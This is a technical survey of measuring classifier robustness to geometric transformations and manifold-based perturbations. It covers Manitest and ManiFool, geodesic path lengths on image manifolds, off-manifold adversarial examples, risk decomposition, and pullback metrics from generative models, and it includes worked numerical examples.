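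Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths in a graph is almost the same, but its paths can only follow the graph's edges. On a square grid with unit spacing and no diagonal edges, it gives a distance of 2 between opposite corners of a cell, although the true distance is 1.41. Fast marching allows paths to cross the cell. To update a node, it estimates the distance at each point on the segment between two finished neighbours by interpolation, then adds the length under G of the remaining step to the node. The smallest of these sums has a closed form, found by solving a quadratic equation.

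Manitest adds a stopping rule. Whenever a node becomes final, the program applies that node's transformation to the image and runs the classifier. If the label has changed, the search stops and returns the node's computed distance divided by the image norm. Because nodes become final in order of distance, this node is the nearest one on the grid that changes the label, up to the error in the computed distances. The program creates nodes only when it reaches them, so it spends no time on distant transformations. Fawzi and Frossard capped the search at 50,000 iterations, but their searches never reached the cap.

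The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the nearest label change is about 10 grid steps away in each direction, the surrounding box contains 441 nodes for two parameters, 194,481 for four and about 86 million for six. Coarser grids take less computation but can miss a label change between nodes. The experiments used steps of half a pixel for shifts, 0.1 for scale and π/20 (9 degrees) for rotation. In *Discretization of Parametrizable Signal Manifolds*, Vural and Frossard (2011) found that samples chosen to fit the manifold's geometry gave better estimates of the distance from an image to the manifold than regular grids, which use equal steps in the parameters.

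Accuracy also depends on how much the metric varies with direction. Sliding our bar sideways adds 4.47 to the distance per pixel, but sliding it up or down adds only √8, or 2.83, because its top and bottom edges are short. When G is a multiple of the identity matrix at every point, fast marching converges to the true distance as the grid gets finer. It is not guaranteed to do so for strongly anisotropic metrics, where the length of a step varies a lot with direction, because the shortest path to a node may come through a neighbour whose distance is not yet final. Fawzi and Frossard report that the anisotropy of their metrics near the identity was moderate but exceeded the theoretical limit. They still found the distances accurate in practice when the steps were small enough, and note that existing methods for anisotropic metrics could replace fast marching.

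### What Manitest found

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), one linear and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved decision boundaries. The other two were a small convolutional network and a scattering classifier, whose fixed filters are designed to be stable under shifts and small deformations.

| | Linear SVM | RBF-SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering |
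|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, scaling and rotation | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, similarity transformations | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Scores are lowest for similarity transformations because that family contains the other two, which gives the attacker more transformations to choose from. The network and the scattering classifier differ clearly on shifts, even though their errors on an ordinary test set are nearly the same.

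Training data had as large an effect as the type of classifier. When Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the training set, the RBF-SVM's score for similarity transformations rose by about 50 per cent. It then scored higher than the convolutional network, which was trained without the extra digits, and about the same as scattering.

They also trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The score increased with depth for all three families of transformations. Adding the third layer raised it strongly, although the test error fell only from 25.0 to 22.7 per cent. Even so, for images with an average score or lower, the transformation that changed the three-layer network's answer was hardly visible.

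Scores on CIFAR-10 were much lower than on MNIST, and Fawzi and Frossard suggest that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs. Dividing by the image norm may explain part of the gap. A photograph's norm includes its overall brightness, which a small shift hardly changes, while a digit on a black background has no such component. This does not affect comparisons between classifiers on the same images.

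### ManiFool: following the gradient

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduces ManiFool, an algorithm designed to compute the same score for large networks and larger families of transformations. ManiFool moves step by step towards the decision boundary instead of using a grid.

Suppose the classifier computes a number for each class and picks the class with the largest. Let g be the number for the original class minus the number for some other class, so that the classifier prefers the other class when g is negative. The gradient ∇g gives the pixel changes that would raise g fastest, but following it backwards would leave the manifold. ManiFool therefore projects it onto the tangent space at the current image:

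u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇g

The result u is a direction in the transformation parameters, and JᵀJ is the metric matrix G again. A search along u sets the step size, and a momentum term adds part of the previous step so the walk is less likely to get stuck.

A straight step in the tangent space also leaves the manifold, so ManiFool maps it back with a retraction, a smooth map from the tangent space to the manifold that agrees with the straight step to first order. For rotations, shifts, scalings and their combinations, the retraction computes the exponential of the matrix that represents the small step and applies the resulting transformation to the image. ManiFool repeats the procedure until the label changes. It does this for each of the few most probable other classes and keeps the transformation with the smallest distance.

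To measure geodesic distance, ManiFool assumes that the shortest path from the identity to the final transformation follows a single fixed direction. It divides this path into small steps and adds up the L2 distances between successive images. A metric learned from data requires methods that adjust the path to shorten it.

Kanbak and colleagues ran ManiFool and Manitest on 1,000 MNIST images with the same small convolutional network. They used the direct path to measure the transformations that both methods found, so the differences in score come only from the search.

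| Transformations | Parameters | ManiFool score | Time per image | Manitest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotation | 3 | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotation and scaling | 4 | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

For two parameters, ManiFool's score is 9 per cent too high and the method saves almost no time. For four parameters, the score is within 1 per cent and takes about a tenth of the time. An earlier version did worse, according to Kanbak's master's thesis, *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (2017). It found a label-changing shift for only 60.7 per cent of images, because it often got stuck in local minima, though it succeeded on 96 per cent for similarity transformations. Kanbak averaged the scores over the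 successes only, which probably leaves out the images on which the classifier was hardest to fool, so such an average should be reported with the success rate.

### Why the value is an upper estimate

The true score is the minimum over all label-changing transformations and all paths to them. ManiFool finds one transformation, which may not be the nearest, and measures one path, which may not be the shortest. Either error makes the result too large. Manitest's grid can also miss the nearest label change, and Kanbak saw cases where ManiFool found a closer one.

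When scaling is allowed, the direct path can be much longer than the shortest one. Consider a disc of radius R with slightly blurred edges. Leaving out a constant factor that depends on the blur, the path that slides the disc a distance D has length D√(πR). Shrinking the disc to a point has length ∫₀ᴿ √(2πr) dr, and growing it again somewhere else has the same length, for a total of (4/3)√(2π) R^(3/2). This is shorter than sliding whenever D exceeds about 1.9R, which is less than the disc's diameter. The classifier's output would normally change before the disc vanished, so Manitest would stop earlier, but a path that shrinks the shape a little, moves it and enlarges it again can still be shorter than the direct one.

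Steps that are too long cause an error in the opposite direction, because the straight line between two sampled images is shorter than the path along the manifold, which makes the sum of L2 distances too small. The 4-pixel shift of our bar has length 8.9 when measured in one step and 12.6 in two. It reaches 17.9 only when the steps are one pixel or less.

In his thesis, Kanbak compared the direct path with fast marching on 200 digits, with three random shifts per digit of up to 6 pixels in each direction. The two distances had a correlation of 0.9988, but the direct one was 0.11 lower on average, against a mean of 2.52. He attributes the difference to the cut corners. The check supports using the direct path for shifts, where it is nearly the shortest anyway. It did not include rotation or scaling, where that assumption is more doubtful.

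### Results on larger networks

ManiFool made it possible to compare networks trained on ImageNet. Kanbak and colleagues tested AlexNet and several versions of VGG and ResNet, published between 2012 and 2016, on 5,000 validation images. Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks had higher scores. Across families, the 18-layer ResNet scored lower than the 16-layer VGG, which in turn scored lower than the 50-layer ResNet despite having more parameters, so neither depth nor parameter count alone determined the ranking.

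They also measured the geodesic distance at which random transformations change the label of half the images. The two measures were correlated but ranked the networks differently. The 34-layer and 50-layer ResNets withstood random transformations better than any of the VGG networks.

When a photograph shifts, a strip at the edge of the frame has no pixels, and both methods normally fill it with black. Unlike with digits, this strip adds to the path length and may itself affect the classifier. For the ImageNet tests in his thesis, Kanbak limited these effects by transforming a larger image and then cropping the central 224 by 224 pixels.

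Kanbak and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with images that ManiFool had transformed until their labels changed. After one extra pass through the data, the network's score for affine transformations rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass with random transformations of the same median size gave 1.55, and one with unaltered images gave 1.10. Random transformations therefore produced about two thirds of the gain that ManiFool's transformations did.

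Since ManiFool produced both the training images and the score, part of the rise could simply reflect a less successful search. This objection does not apply to the results for random transformations. After five passes, the network made considerably fewer errors on randomly transformed images of the same geodesic size, although its test accuracy fell by 0.6 per cent.

### Sharp edges and resolution

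The path length of 17.9 for our bar depends on the size of the pixels. If we draw the same picture at double resolution, the bar is 20 pixels high and moves 8 pixels. Each new pixel covers a quarter of the old area, so we give its squared change a quarter of the weight. The chord is still √(320/4), or 8.9. Each one-pixel step now changes 40 pixels and has length √(40/4), or 3.16, and eight of them add up to 25.3. Another doubling gives 35.8, and the path length keeps growing without limit. Dividing by the image norm does not help, because the norm is 6.32 at every resolution, so the score for the same movement still rises from 2.83 to 4.00 with the first doubling.

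This happens because the path turns through a right angle at every pixel. Until the bar has moved by its own width, each step changes pixels that no earlier step changed, so the steps are perpendicular to one another in ambient space. By Pythagoras, n steps of length s give a chord of length s√n, while the path has length sn. Finer pixels produce more turns.

*The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) shows that this is a general property of images with sharp edges. If the edges move as a parameter changes, the L2 distance between nearby images is at least proportional to the square root of the change. With square-root scaling, halving the change only reduces the distance to about 71 per cent of its previous value, so the ratio of distance to change grows without limit as the change shrinks, and the derivative does not exist. Wakin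 and colleagues note that no other choice of parameters fixes this. In an ideal image with infinitely fine pixels, the matrix G is therefore undefined and every path that moves an edge has infinite length. Paths through actual images have finite length only because pixels have a finite size.

The manifold also has no fixed tangent directions. For a moving disc, Wakin and colleagues fitted a plane to the images within a small neighbourhood, then halved the neighbourhood and fitted another plane, which was about 30 degrees from the first. On a smooth surface this angle would shrink towards zero as the neighbourhood shrank, but here the planes keep turning into new dimensions until the neighbourhood is as small as a pixel. The arc-chord bound, by which the geodesic distance between close points is almost equal to the L2 distance, does not apply to such images because it requires a positive reach.

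The remedy is to blur the images before measuring. Wakin and colleagues use a Gaussian filter, which removes the sharp edges and makes the manifold differentiable. The length then converges as the pixels get finer, but its value depends on the width of the blur. The values below are for a bar 10 pixels high and 20 pixels wide that moves 4 pixels sideways, with all lengths in units of the original pixels.

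| Standard deviation of the blur | Path length | Chord |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 pixel | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 pixels | 5.9 | 5.5 |

With a blur of half a pixel, the path is 62 per cent longer than the chord, but with a blur of two pixels it is only 8 per cent longer. Too much blur therefore removes the difference between the two lengths, which is the reason for computing path length. Blur also removes detail, which is why *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* describes smoothing as unsatisfactory. An evaluator can measure lengths on blurred copies and still give the classifier the sharp images, so that the blur affects only the measured lengths.

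For small blurs, the length is nearly proportional to 1/√s, where s is the standard deviation of the blur. Multiplying the length by √s and letting s shrink to zero gives a finite distance that doesn't depend on the blur. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses this approach for a moving square, and notes that the result is a new geodesic distance rather than one inherited from the L2 norm. The bounds that relate geodesic distance to L2 certificates do not apply to it.

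It is usually simpler to fix the resolution and the blur and report them with the score. Scores remain comparable between classifiers tested on the same images at the same resolution, but not between different datasets. If edges are one pixel wide in both versions of a picture, the score for the same movement is about 2.6 times as high at 224 by 224 pixels as at 32 by 32, because the resolution is seven times as high and √7 is about 2.6.

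We can also replace the L2 norm itself. *Wassmap* (2022) compares images by Wasserstein distance, the kind of transport distance that Dohmatob's theorem uses, but with brightness in place of probability. If we scale the bar's total brightness to 1, a shift of 4 pixels has a Wasserstein distance of 4, measured in original pixels, at any resolution and with or without blur. The path and the chord then have the same length, and *Wassmap* proves that for some families of images these distances are enough to recover the transformation parameters. However, a sharp-edged image can change very little in Wasserstein distance but much more in L2 distance, so an L2 certificate of radius r does not guarantee a Wasserstein radius of any fixed fraction of r.

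## What to do when the perturbed image lies off the manifold

Geodesic distance is defined only between two points on the manifold, and most adversarial examples are not on it. An attack that limits only the norm of the perturbation can end anywhere in the norm ball, and almost all points in the ball are off the manifold. No path along the manifold reaches such a point, so its distance from the original is infinite under the convention used for separate pieces of the manifold. Any finite limit on geodesic distance would then exclude the perturbation, even if nobody could see it. Rotated and shifted images don't have this problem because rotation and shifting keep them on the manifold.

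### How far ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured this on a synthetic dataset called FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A known program draws every image, so the manifold is known. They attacked a classifier by changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped when the label changed. They then looked for each adversarial example's projection, the nearest point on the manifold, by keeping the letter and font fixed and searching for the transformation that gave the closest image in L2 distance.

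The projection was almost always the original image. The distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was therefore about equal to the L2 norm of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold.

Nobody has such a program for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours. They then projected the perturbed image onto this space by least squares. The distance to the manifold was again about equal to the norm of the perturbation.

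These results are weak evidence, because a random perturbation would give nearly the same ones. In a space of 784 pixel values, a 50-dimensional flat space contains on average 6.4 per cent of a random perturbation's squared length, so the perturbation's distance to the flat space is about 97 per cent of its norm. On FONTS, where only a few parameters vary, the distance is over 99 per cent of the norm. The FONTS search also kept the font fixed, so it could not find a closer image in another font. For EMNIST, there is a simpler argument that attacks leave the manifold. Some background pixels have the same value in every image, so an attack that changes any of them must produce an image off the manifold.

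Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, directly measured the angle between adversarial perturbations and the normal space. Their data lie on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, one for each class. They placed the circles in larger and larger spaces by adding coordinates that are zero for every data point, which increases the codimension, D − d, the number of normal directions. Each perturbation was a single step of length 1 in the direction that raised the trained network's loss fastest. The last column below gives the share we would expect for random directions.

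| Codimension | Attack steps within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attack's direction is clearly more likely to be nearly normal to the manifold than a random direction is. At codimension 100 the two are about equally likely to be nearly normal, and at 500 the random direction is more likely to be. The manifold of photographs has a far higher codimension, so almost every random direction is nearly normal to it. Ordinary attacks on photographs should therefore leave the manifold, but a small angle to the normal space is no evidence that they choose normal directions more often than chance would.

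### Why networks make errors there

The codimension is also called the ambient-intrinsic dimension gap. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates the intrinsic dimension of MNIST digits at between 13 and 38, depending on the method, while each image has 784 pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 9 to 32, while each image has 3,072 pixel values. Training images vary little or not at all in the remaining directions, so a network can't learn from them how to respond to changes there. This does not yet explain why the network responds to those changes at all.

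One explanation for vulnerability off the manifold is that some weights keep their random starting values. If a coordinate is zero in every training input, as in the circles experiment, the gradient for the first-layer weights attached to it is also zero, so without weight decay training never changes them. An attacker can then exploit these weights by changing that coordinate. Haldar and colleagues credit an explanation of this type to Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, but argue that these weights become negligible when training runs to convergence. In their own simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly less vulnerable off the manifold.

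They propose a different mechanism and prove a theorem about it for two-layer networks. The data form clusters, each a flat d-dimensional piece of a larger space with its own random offset. Part of the offset is normal to the cluster and is the same for every point in it, so it predicts the label just as the real signal does. The trained network gives this part some weight, and an attacker can cancel it without changing the signal.

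As the gap grows, the theorem's upper bound on the L∞ size of a successful off-manifold perturbation shrinks to zero, because the attacker can spread the change over more coordinates. The bound on its L2 size also falls, but levels off. For on-manifold perturbations, the L∞ bound does not shrink to zero, and the L2 bound is comparable to the off-manifold one or slightly smaller. We cannot tell from upper bounds alone which kind of error is nearer, but these suggest that the answer may depend on the norm.

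To test the effect of the gap on real images, Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds pixels but leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. With wider borders, smaller L2 perturbations fooled the network, and L∞ attacks also became more effective. They then trained networks to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at three resolutions. As the number of pixel values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, robustness to L∞ attacks fell, while one estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed between 28.9 and 31.3. However, the same L∞ limit allows an L2 norm five times as large at the highest resolution as at the lowest, which may account for part of the fall. The border experiment is better evidence because the effect also appeared under L2.

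Errors can be avoided even when the gap is large. On the two circles, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each input the label of the closest training point, on the perturbed points they had created for their networks. It labelled essentially all of them correctly at every codimension. They also prove that such a classifier is correct throughout a tube around the manifold if the training points are dense enough, and that how dense they must be depends on the spacing between the classes rather than on the number of pixels. Training a network on perturbed points inside balls around the samples works less well, because with a fixed number of samples, the share of the tube's volume that the balls cover shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows.

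*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. The experimenters sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. They computed the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. A second method, which estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances to each sample's two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

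If the inputs that a network accepts as cats (its perceptual manifold for cats) fill most directions of the ambient space, a photograph of a dog is likely to be close to one of them. In a simple model that replaces the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random points is 512. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds were more robust to L∞ attacks, but even the most robust networks had manifolds whose dimension was far from that of natural images.

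A perceptual manifold has the full dimension of the ambient space, unlike a data manifold, which is a thin surface. This is because a network's output changes continuously with its input, so every point with a probability above 0.9 has a small region around it that also qualifies. The participation ratio therefore describes how evenly the samples spread, and starting from uniform noise may itself make them spread widely. The correlation across networks is informative, but it doesn't prove that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

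Errors also occur on the data manifold. In the experiment with concentric spheres, the search found them without leaving the sphere. Stutz and colleagues found them on FONTS, where the manifold is known, and on learned approximations of the manifolds of three real image collections. Typical examples were an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These errors were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually required a larger change in pixel space. An unrestricted attack tends to end off the manifold because errors there are closer, even when the classifier also makes errors on the manifold.

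### Projecting the image and reporting two distances

We can measure the size of a perturbation with two numbers. Let π(x′) be the projection of the perturbed image x′ onto the manifold. The distance off the manifold is ‖x′ − π(x′)‖₂, and the distance along it is the geodesic distance from x to π(x′).

Suppose the manifold is the circle of radius 1 and the original image is at (1, 0). A move to (1.3, 0) is normal to the circle. The new point projects back to the original, so its distance is 0.30 off the circle and 0 along it. A move to (1, 0.3) has the same L2 size but is tangent to the circle. The new point is √1.09 ≈ 1.044 from the centre, so it is 0.044 off the circle. It projects to the point at angle arctan 0.3, so the distance along the circle is 0.291. The tangent move leaves the circle because the circle curves away from the tangent line.

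| Perturbed point | L2 size | Distance off | Distance along |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.044 | 0.291 |
| (0.955, 0.297) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.301 |
| (−0.01, 0) | 1.01 | 0.99 | 3.14 |

The last row shows a problem with large perturbations. The centre of the circle has no single projection, and moving just past the centre shifts the projection to the opposite side of the circle. A perturbed image that is closer to the manifold than the reach always has a single projection, but that projection can become very sensitive to small changes in the image as its distance from the manifold approaches the reach.

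The pair of distances, one off the manifold and one along it, is informative for small perturbations, but for ordinary adversarial examples it often adds nothing to the L2 norm. On FONTS, the distance off the manifold would almost always equal the L2 norm, and the distance along it would be zero. The geodesic distance along the manifold is useful only when the attack has also changed the content of the image.

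The perturbed image's distance from the manifold also needs a baseline, since camera noise moves even unaltered photographs off the manifold. In an RGB image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per channel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an L2 norm of about 3.9, while a change of 8/255 to every value has a norm of 12.2. An evaluator should therefore project a set of clean test images onto the manifold too and report their typical distance from it. This baseline also shows how much of the distance comes from errors in approximating the manifold.

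Running the classifier on the projection is also useful. If it gives the wrong label, the change along the manifold is enough to cause an error. If it gives the correct label, the attack depended on the part of the perturbation that left the manifold.

### Making departures from the manifold costly

A second remedy is to define a metric on the whole ambient space, so that every perturbed image has a finite distance from the original. Near the manifold, we can divide a small step into a tangent part of length t and a normal part of length n, and give the step the length

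√(t² + λ²n²)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary L2 length. As λ grows, shortest paths between points on the manifold stay closer to it.

For the circle, let the tangent part run around the centre and the normal part run towards or away from it. With λ = 10, the move to (1.3, 0) now has a length of 3.0, almost as long as a path halfway round the circle. The move to (1, 0.3) has a length of 0.53, and the move to (0.955, 0.297), which ends on the circle, still has a length of 0.30. All three perturbations have the same L2 size, but the one that stays on the manifold is now the shortest.

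This approach also makes the distance between separate class manifolds finite. The two spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 would be 3.0 apart rather than infinitely far apart. If λ is at least 1, every step is at least as long under the new metric as under L2, so an L2 certificate of radius r also covers the ball of radius r under the new metric.

The drawback is that λ sets how much moving off the manifold counts relative to moving along it, and in this form nothing in the data determines its value. With λ = 100, the move to (1.3, 0) would have a length of 30. Metrics based on the data density or the score derive the penalty from the data, though they have parameters of their own. A ranking of perturbations by any metric means little unless it holds under reasonable changes to the penalty.

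### Restricting the claim

The remaining remedy is to measure only on-manifold perturbations and report that restriction. The Manitest and ManiFool scores are already limited in this way, since both methods use only transformed copies of an image. The evaluator needs no projection or penalty and can use the geodesic threat model unchanged.

A classifier can do well on this measure and still make errors off the manifold, even at tiny L2 distances. The clearest way to compare classifiers is to report robust accuracy both on the manifold and under an ordinary norm limit. The pair of distances that a projection gives is more useful for describing an individual adversarial example.

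### Splitting the risk

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, apply the same division to the classifier's error rate. They define four quantities for a budget ε:

- the standard risk R_std is the probability of an error on an unaltered input;
- the adversarial risk R_adv(ε) is the probability that an error lies within L2 distance ε;
- the normal risk R_nor(ε) allows only perturbations at right angles to the manifold at the input;
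- the in-manifold risk R_in(ε) allows only points on the manifold within L2 distance ε.

The lower side of their bound is immediate, because normal and in-manifold attacks are special cases of unrestricted ones. R_adv(ε) is therefore at least as large as R_nor(ε) and R_in(ε), apart from perturbations of length exactly ε. The upper side, for a budget small enough that projections are unique, is

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + R_near(ε)

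The last term, the nearby normal risk, is the probability that an input has no error in its own normal directions and none on the manifold within 2ε, but some manifold point within 2ε has an error in one of its normal directions.

The terms come from the possible cases for an input x that has an error x′ within distance ε. If x is misclassified, it counts towards the standard risk. If x′ − x is normal to the manifold, x counts towards the normal risk. Otherwise, x′ projects to the nearest manifold point p. Since x is on the manifold and within ε of x′, p is also within ε of x′, and so within 2ε of x. If the classifier is wrong at p, x counts towards the in-manifold risk. If it is right at p, x′ is an error in a normal direction from p, and x counts towards the nearby normal risk.

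Zhang and colleagues measure in-manifold perturbations by chord distance. For a manifold of reach τ, the arc-chord bound lets us replace the chord limit 2ε with a geodesic limit of 2τ arcsin(ε/τ). With τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.2003, a negligible change.

They also prove that the nearby normal risk cannot be left out. Suppose the data lie evenly on a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and every point has the same label. The classifier is correct on the segment and up to a height of 1 on either side, except at n dips, each 1/n² wide, where it is correct only up to a height of ε/2. The standard and in-manifold risks are zero. The normal risk is the total width of the dips, n × 1/n² = 1/n.

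With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the normal risk is 1 per cent, but the adversarial risk is 100 per cent. No input is more than 0.0098 from a dip, so an attacker can fool the classifier on every input by moving slightly sideways and then up by just over 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.051. Neither restricted risk covers this attack, because it needs a small tangent movement and a small normal movement together.

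In the proof for this example, the normal risk only approaches zero as n grows, although the abstract describes a case in which both restricted risks are zero and the standard adversarial risk is not. If the normal risk is exactly zero, the paper proves that the nearby normal risk is also zero, provided the classifier's score is continuous and its decision boundary has no thick regions. The adversarial risk is then at most R_std + R_in(2ε). An evaluator who finds a normal risk of 1 per cent can't treat it as zero, because the example has that risk and no robustness at all.

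The upper bound held in the experiments but was loose. For a small network that separates the left half of the unit circle from the right half, the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 was 7.1 per cent and the bound was 16.5 per cent. Even a classifier with the ideal boundary would have an adversarial risk of about 6.4 per cent, because that share of the circle lies within 0.1 of the line between the classes. Almost all the measured risk therefore comes from inputs near a true change of label. The experiments tested the inequality on simple shapes and did not measure the normal risk for photographs.

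### Whether an attacker would stay on the manifold

Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel value and has no reason to stay on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues object that defences against small perturbations assume rules that do not reflect real security problems. They are criticising the small norm ball, but their objection applies at least as strongly to a geodesic limit. For example, a pirate who adds a border to a video gains nothing by making the result look like a natural frame. Restricting an evaluation to the manifold can also hide the easiest attacks, since an unrestricted search usually finds attacks off the manifold.

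The reply is that distance along the manifold measures robustness to natural variation, such as a different camera angle or style of handwriting, which occurs without an attacker. Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors, meaning failures on inputs that could have appeared in an ordinary test set. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that errors found by optimisation are still errors and worth removing where possible. They recommend presenting much of this research as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

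This reply justifies the measurement but not its use as a security guarantee. A guarantee would also require showing that a classifier's normal risk at budget ε is zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in that case, the classifier's standard risk and its in-manifold risk at 2ε together limit the success of every L2 attack of size ε, including attacks that leave the manifold.

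## Metrics taken from a generative model, a feature network or the classifier

Rotations and shifts produce only a small part of the data manifold. To measure a change in handwriting style or facial expression, an evaluator has to approximate the rest of it, usually with a generative model. The model's generator g, a neural network trained on sample images, turns a short list of numbers z (the latent code) into an image. The set of all images g(z) approximates the data manifold, and the latent codes are coordinates on it, as angles and shifts are on a transformation manifold.

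### The pullback metric of a generator

Let J be the Jacobian of g at z, the matrix whose columns are the derivative images for the latent numbers zᵢ. The pullback metric then has the same form as for transformations:

G(z) = JᵀJ

Take the generator g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁²), which bends a flat sheet into a trough in three dimensions. The columns of J are (1, 0, 2z₁) and (0, 1, 0), so G is diagonal with entries 1 + 4z₁² and 1. The path from z₁ = −1 to z₁ = 1 with z₂ = 0 has length

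∫ √(1 + 4t²) dt, from t = −1 to 1, which is 2.96.

The latent distance between the endpoints is 2. The chord distance is also 2, because both ends of the trough are at the same height.

Now relabel the first coordinate by writing z₁ = u³. The surface is unchanged, but the point with z₁ = 0.125 now has u = 0.5. Its latent distance from the point with z₁ = 0 therefore rises from 0.125 to 0.5, while the length of the path between them is 0.126 in both cases. The entries of G change with the coordinates in exactly the way needed to keep lengths the same. (At u = 0 the first entry of the new G is zero, but this does not affect the length of the path.)

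A budget in latent units does depend on the coordinate labels. An attacker who may change u by 0.5 can move 0.126 along the surface from u = 0, but 10.7 from u = 1. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) criticize latent distances in general for having no physical units and depending on details of the network. If two evaluators train different generators on the same images, the same latent budget may allow very different changes.

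For the formula to apply, *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) requires J to have full rank everywhere, so that every latent step changes the image. Smooth, monotonic activation functions and full-rank weight matrices in the generator are enough to ensure this. Even then, the surface may cross itself, and two different codes then produce the same image. The distance between two images is then the smallest distance over all the codes that produce them.

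*Geometry-Aware Hamiltonian Variational Auto-Encoder* (2020) objects that these metrics constrain the choice of model, because G varies smoothly only if the generator is at least twice continuously differentiable. Networks with kinked activation functions such as ReLU don't meet this condition. We can still add up the lengths of short steps on their surfaces, but methods that use derivatives of G may fail at the kinks.

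A real photograph rarely lies exactly on the generated surface. Shao and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has a generator and an encoder that maps images to latent codes. They passed each photograph through the encoder and then the generator, and measured distances between the reconstructions. An evaluator who does this with an adversarial example should also report the L2 distance between the example and its reconstruction, which serves as the distance off the manifold.

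### Where the generator has no data

Training determines the generator's output only near the codes of training images. Elsewhere the output is an extrapolation. If the generator produces nearly the same image throughout a region of the latent space that contains no such codes, G is close to zero there, and a shortest path can cross the region while adding almost no length. The distance between two images can then be short even though no sequence of realistic images connects them.

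Arvanitidis and colleagues correct for this with the generator's own uncertainty. The generator of a VAE can produce a mean image μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for each pixel value, so that a random image is μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε, where ε is standard normal noise and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The Jacobian is then random too. When we average JᵀJ over the noise, the cross terms vanish because ε has mean zero, which leaves

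G(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The first term is the metric of the mean image, and the second measures how fast the standard deviations change.

Suppose the mean image stays constant across a gap in the data, while the standard deviation of each of 784 pixel values rises from 0.1 to 1 and falls back again. Under the first term alone, crossing the gap has length zero. The second term adds √784 × 0.9, or 25.2, on the way up and the same on the way down, for a total of 50.4. The largest possible L2 distance between two images with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 is 28. Shortest paths will therefore go round the gap where possible.

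This works only if σ rises away from the data. An ordinary network extrapolates σ as badly as μ, and Arvanitidis and colleagues found that its estimates of σ in regions without data were sometimes high and sometimes low. They also looked informally at public VAE code and found that programmers commonly fix the variance at 1 everywhere. The second term is then zero, because it depends only on changes in σ.

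Arvanitidis and colleagues solve this by modelling the precision, 1/σ², as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on clusters of training codes, plus a small positive constant ζ that prevents division by zero. Far from all the clusters, the bumps approach zero and σ rises towards 1/√ζ. This surrounds the data with what they call a "wall", which random walks rarely crossed in their experiments.

The height of the wall depends on ζ, which the evaluator chooses. If σ is 0.1 near the data and there are 784 pixel values, the full climb has length 277 for ζ = 0.01 and about 2,800 for ζ = 0.0001. Beyond the wall σ is level again, so further steps add little. The widths of the bumps, which determine how close to the data the climb begins, also contain a free parameter. These choices should have little effect on distances between images joined by well-sampled regions, but they directly affect any distance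 that includes a climb.

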